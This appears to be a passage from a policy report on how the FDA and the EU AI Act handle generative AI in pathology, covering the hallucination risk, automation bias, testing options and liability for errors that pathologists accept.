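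### The FDA's position on generative devices

A model that drafts a report before the pathologist looks at the slide is a first reader by design, and the FDA has not authorised one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that is generative. Few of the authorised devices are for pathology, whose review panel accounted for nine of 1,430 authorisation records up to December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

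One generative pathology tool, from Modella AI, has an FDA breakthrough designation. According to MedTech Dive, the tool analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but it does not authorise sales or prove that the tool works.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Comments closed on October 19, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

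Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One is how much the software does, from giving information to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. For a drafted cancer report, the consequences are severe, but the software is nearer the safer end of the first scale because a pathologist signs the report. How much safer this makes it depends on how many errors the pathologist catches, which nobody has measured for slide-to-report models, even in the tests of AI-written reports.

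Developers would then test a device in two stages. Benchmarking would measure its knowledge and safety on standard sets of cases. Clinical confirmation would use real or realistic conditions, and the options include:

- running the model on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the model processes current cases but nobody acts on its output
- having clinicians judge the output
- a prospective study.

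The choice among these determines whether automation bias can be measured. Shadow deployment could give a good estimate of the hallucination rate, because experts could compare each draft with the slide and the signed report. It could not show whether pathologists would have signed the errors, which would require a study in which they work with the drafts.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* notes that the FDA's discussion paper names confabulation (hallucination) among the risks. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that these errors can appear entirely credible. The FDA paper does not set an acceptable rate of such errors.

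The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises manufacturers, writes that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make this trade. The trade would be risky in pathology if monitoring depended on incident reports, which are likely to miss most of the model errors that pathologists accept. Another proposed method, having clinicians review a sample of cases, would work better as long as the reviewers do not see the model's answer first.

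Some generative tools may fall outside these rules. Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most current products are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by doing only administrative work.

### What counts as administrative work in pathology

That boundary is hard to draw in a pathology report. *Generative AI Use in Non-Billing Purposes* (Hattab, Gondim and Bumgardner, 2025), a College of American Pathologists webinar, presented uses of generative AI outside diagnosis, including filling in synoptic reports, ordering stains and creating digital stains. The slides carry a disclaimer that these are the panelists' opinions and not the College's position, so they are not a professional standard.

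Some of these uses are fairly safe. In one example, a language model flagged a report that named the right breast in one place and the left in another, a discrepancy that a pathologist can check in seconds. But a wrong grade in a synoptic field can lead to the wrong treatment, just as a wrong label from a classifier can. A digital stain is even less administrative, because the pathologist may base the diagnosis on it.

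In another of the panel's examples, about training, the model compared a resident's benign diagnosis with a senior pathologist's diagnosis of cancer. It suggested that the resident had failed to recognise abnormal nuclei and might lack experience. The model appears to have had only the two short diagnoses as input. Its explanation is plausible but could not be verified from that input, and a resident might take it as real feedback.

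### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, though it does not yet apply to medical devices. It covers high-risk systems, including medical software that an outside body must assess under EU device law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output.

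Article 14's awareness requirement is more explicit than the FDA's rule for pathology software, but awareness is a modest aim. Radiologists who watched a video about AI's pitfalls made about as many errors as those who did not. A developer could probably meet much of this requirement with a clear warning and an override button, but neither would show whether pathologists catch wrong output. Article 14 doesn't itself require a reader study to test this.

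| | Invented findings | Accepted errors | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for pathology software | Not written for generated text | Study with and without the software, no separate result for wrong output | No test |
| FDA discussion paper on generative devices | Named as a risk, no maximum rate | Studies with clinicians are one option | No test among the monitoring methods described |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No maximum rate | Users must be able to stay aware of the bias | No test |

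### Reasons for lighter duties

The FDA's stated aim for generative devices is a "nimble regulatory approach" that follows "least burdensome principles" and gives patients timely access, according to RAPS. Its announcement also links the discussion paper to the Trump administration's wish to bring AI products to market faster. Golshani, who led the count of authorisations and founded GigHz, similarly argues that "delaying something useful has a cost, too."

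His argument has merit, because a long delay would have left some cancers undiagnosed even if the benefit to patients is much smaller than in the Paige experiment. Demands for more evidence should therefore depend on how much harm patients would suffer while it is gathered.

Reporting a separate result for wrong output would take little extra work, because manufacturers already have to run the reader study and would only need to divide the readings by whether the software was right. Planting errors would make the result more precise but require some extra cases. Measuring a hallucination rate takes more work, since experts have to check drafts against slides, but a developer needs to do much of that anyway to find out how well its model performs. The case for lighter duties is strongest for loss of skill. It may take years to appear, so no study before sale could rule it out, and a manufacturer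 can't easily test pathologists in other people's laboratories. A duty to test unaided skill would suit hospitals or professional bodies better.

Companies differ on whether they want fewer rules. The head of UpDoc, which sells AI for following up patients, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, firms would face a patchwork of regulations or hasty reactions to bad actors.

### Who answers for an accepted error

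Under the Paige authorisation, the pathologist makes the final diagnosis and should not base it solely on the program's output. A pathologist who signs out a false alarm as cancer can therefore hardly claim that the software made the diagnosis. The manufacturer is responsible for the testing and an accurate label. Liability law, rather than the authorisation, determines who must compensate a harmed patient, and the answer depends on the country and the facts.

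Under this division, a pathologist who rejects a correct flag may later look negligent, while one who accepts a wrong flag breaks the instruction to judge independently. Pathologists can do better than the software only if they know when it tends to fail, which depends on what the manufacturer has measured and disclosed.

Many generative devices will run on a general model from a different company. Covington reads the FDA's paper as making the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model, but would not have to. If the developer updates the model and the drafts get worse, the manufacturer has to notice, and the FDA is still asking what contracts or technical controls would ensure that it does.

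Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always, and that hospitals should also vet the tools they use. Large academic centres such as hers do much of this vetting themselves. A small laboratory with two pathologists may have too few staff and cases to notice that a program has started to miss a rare cancer.
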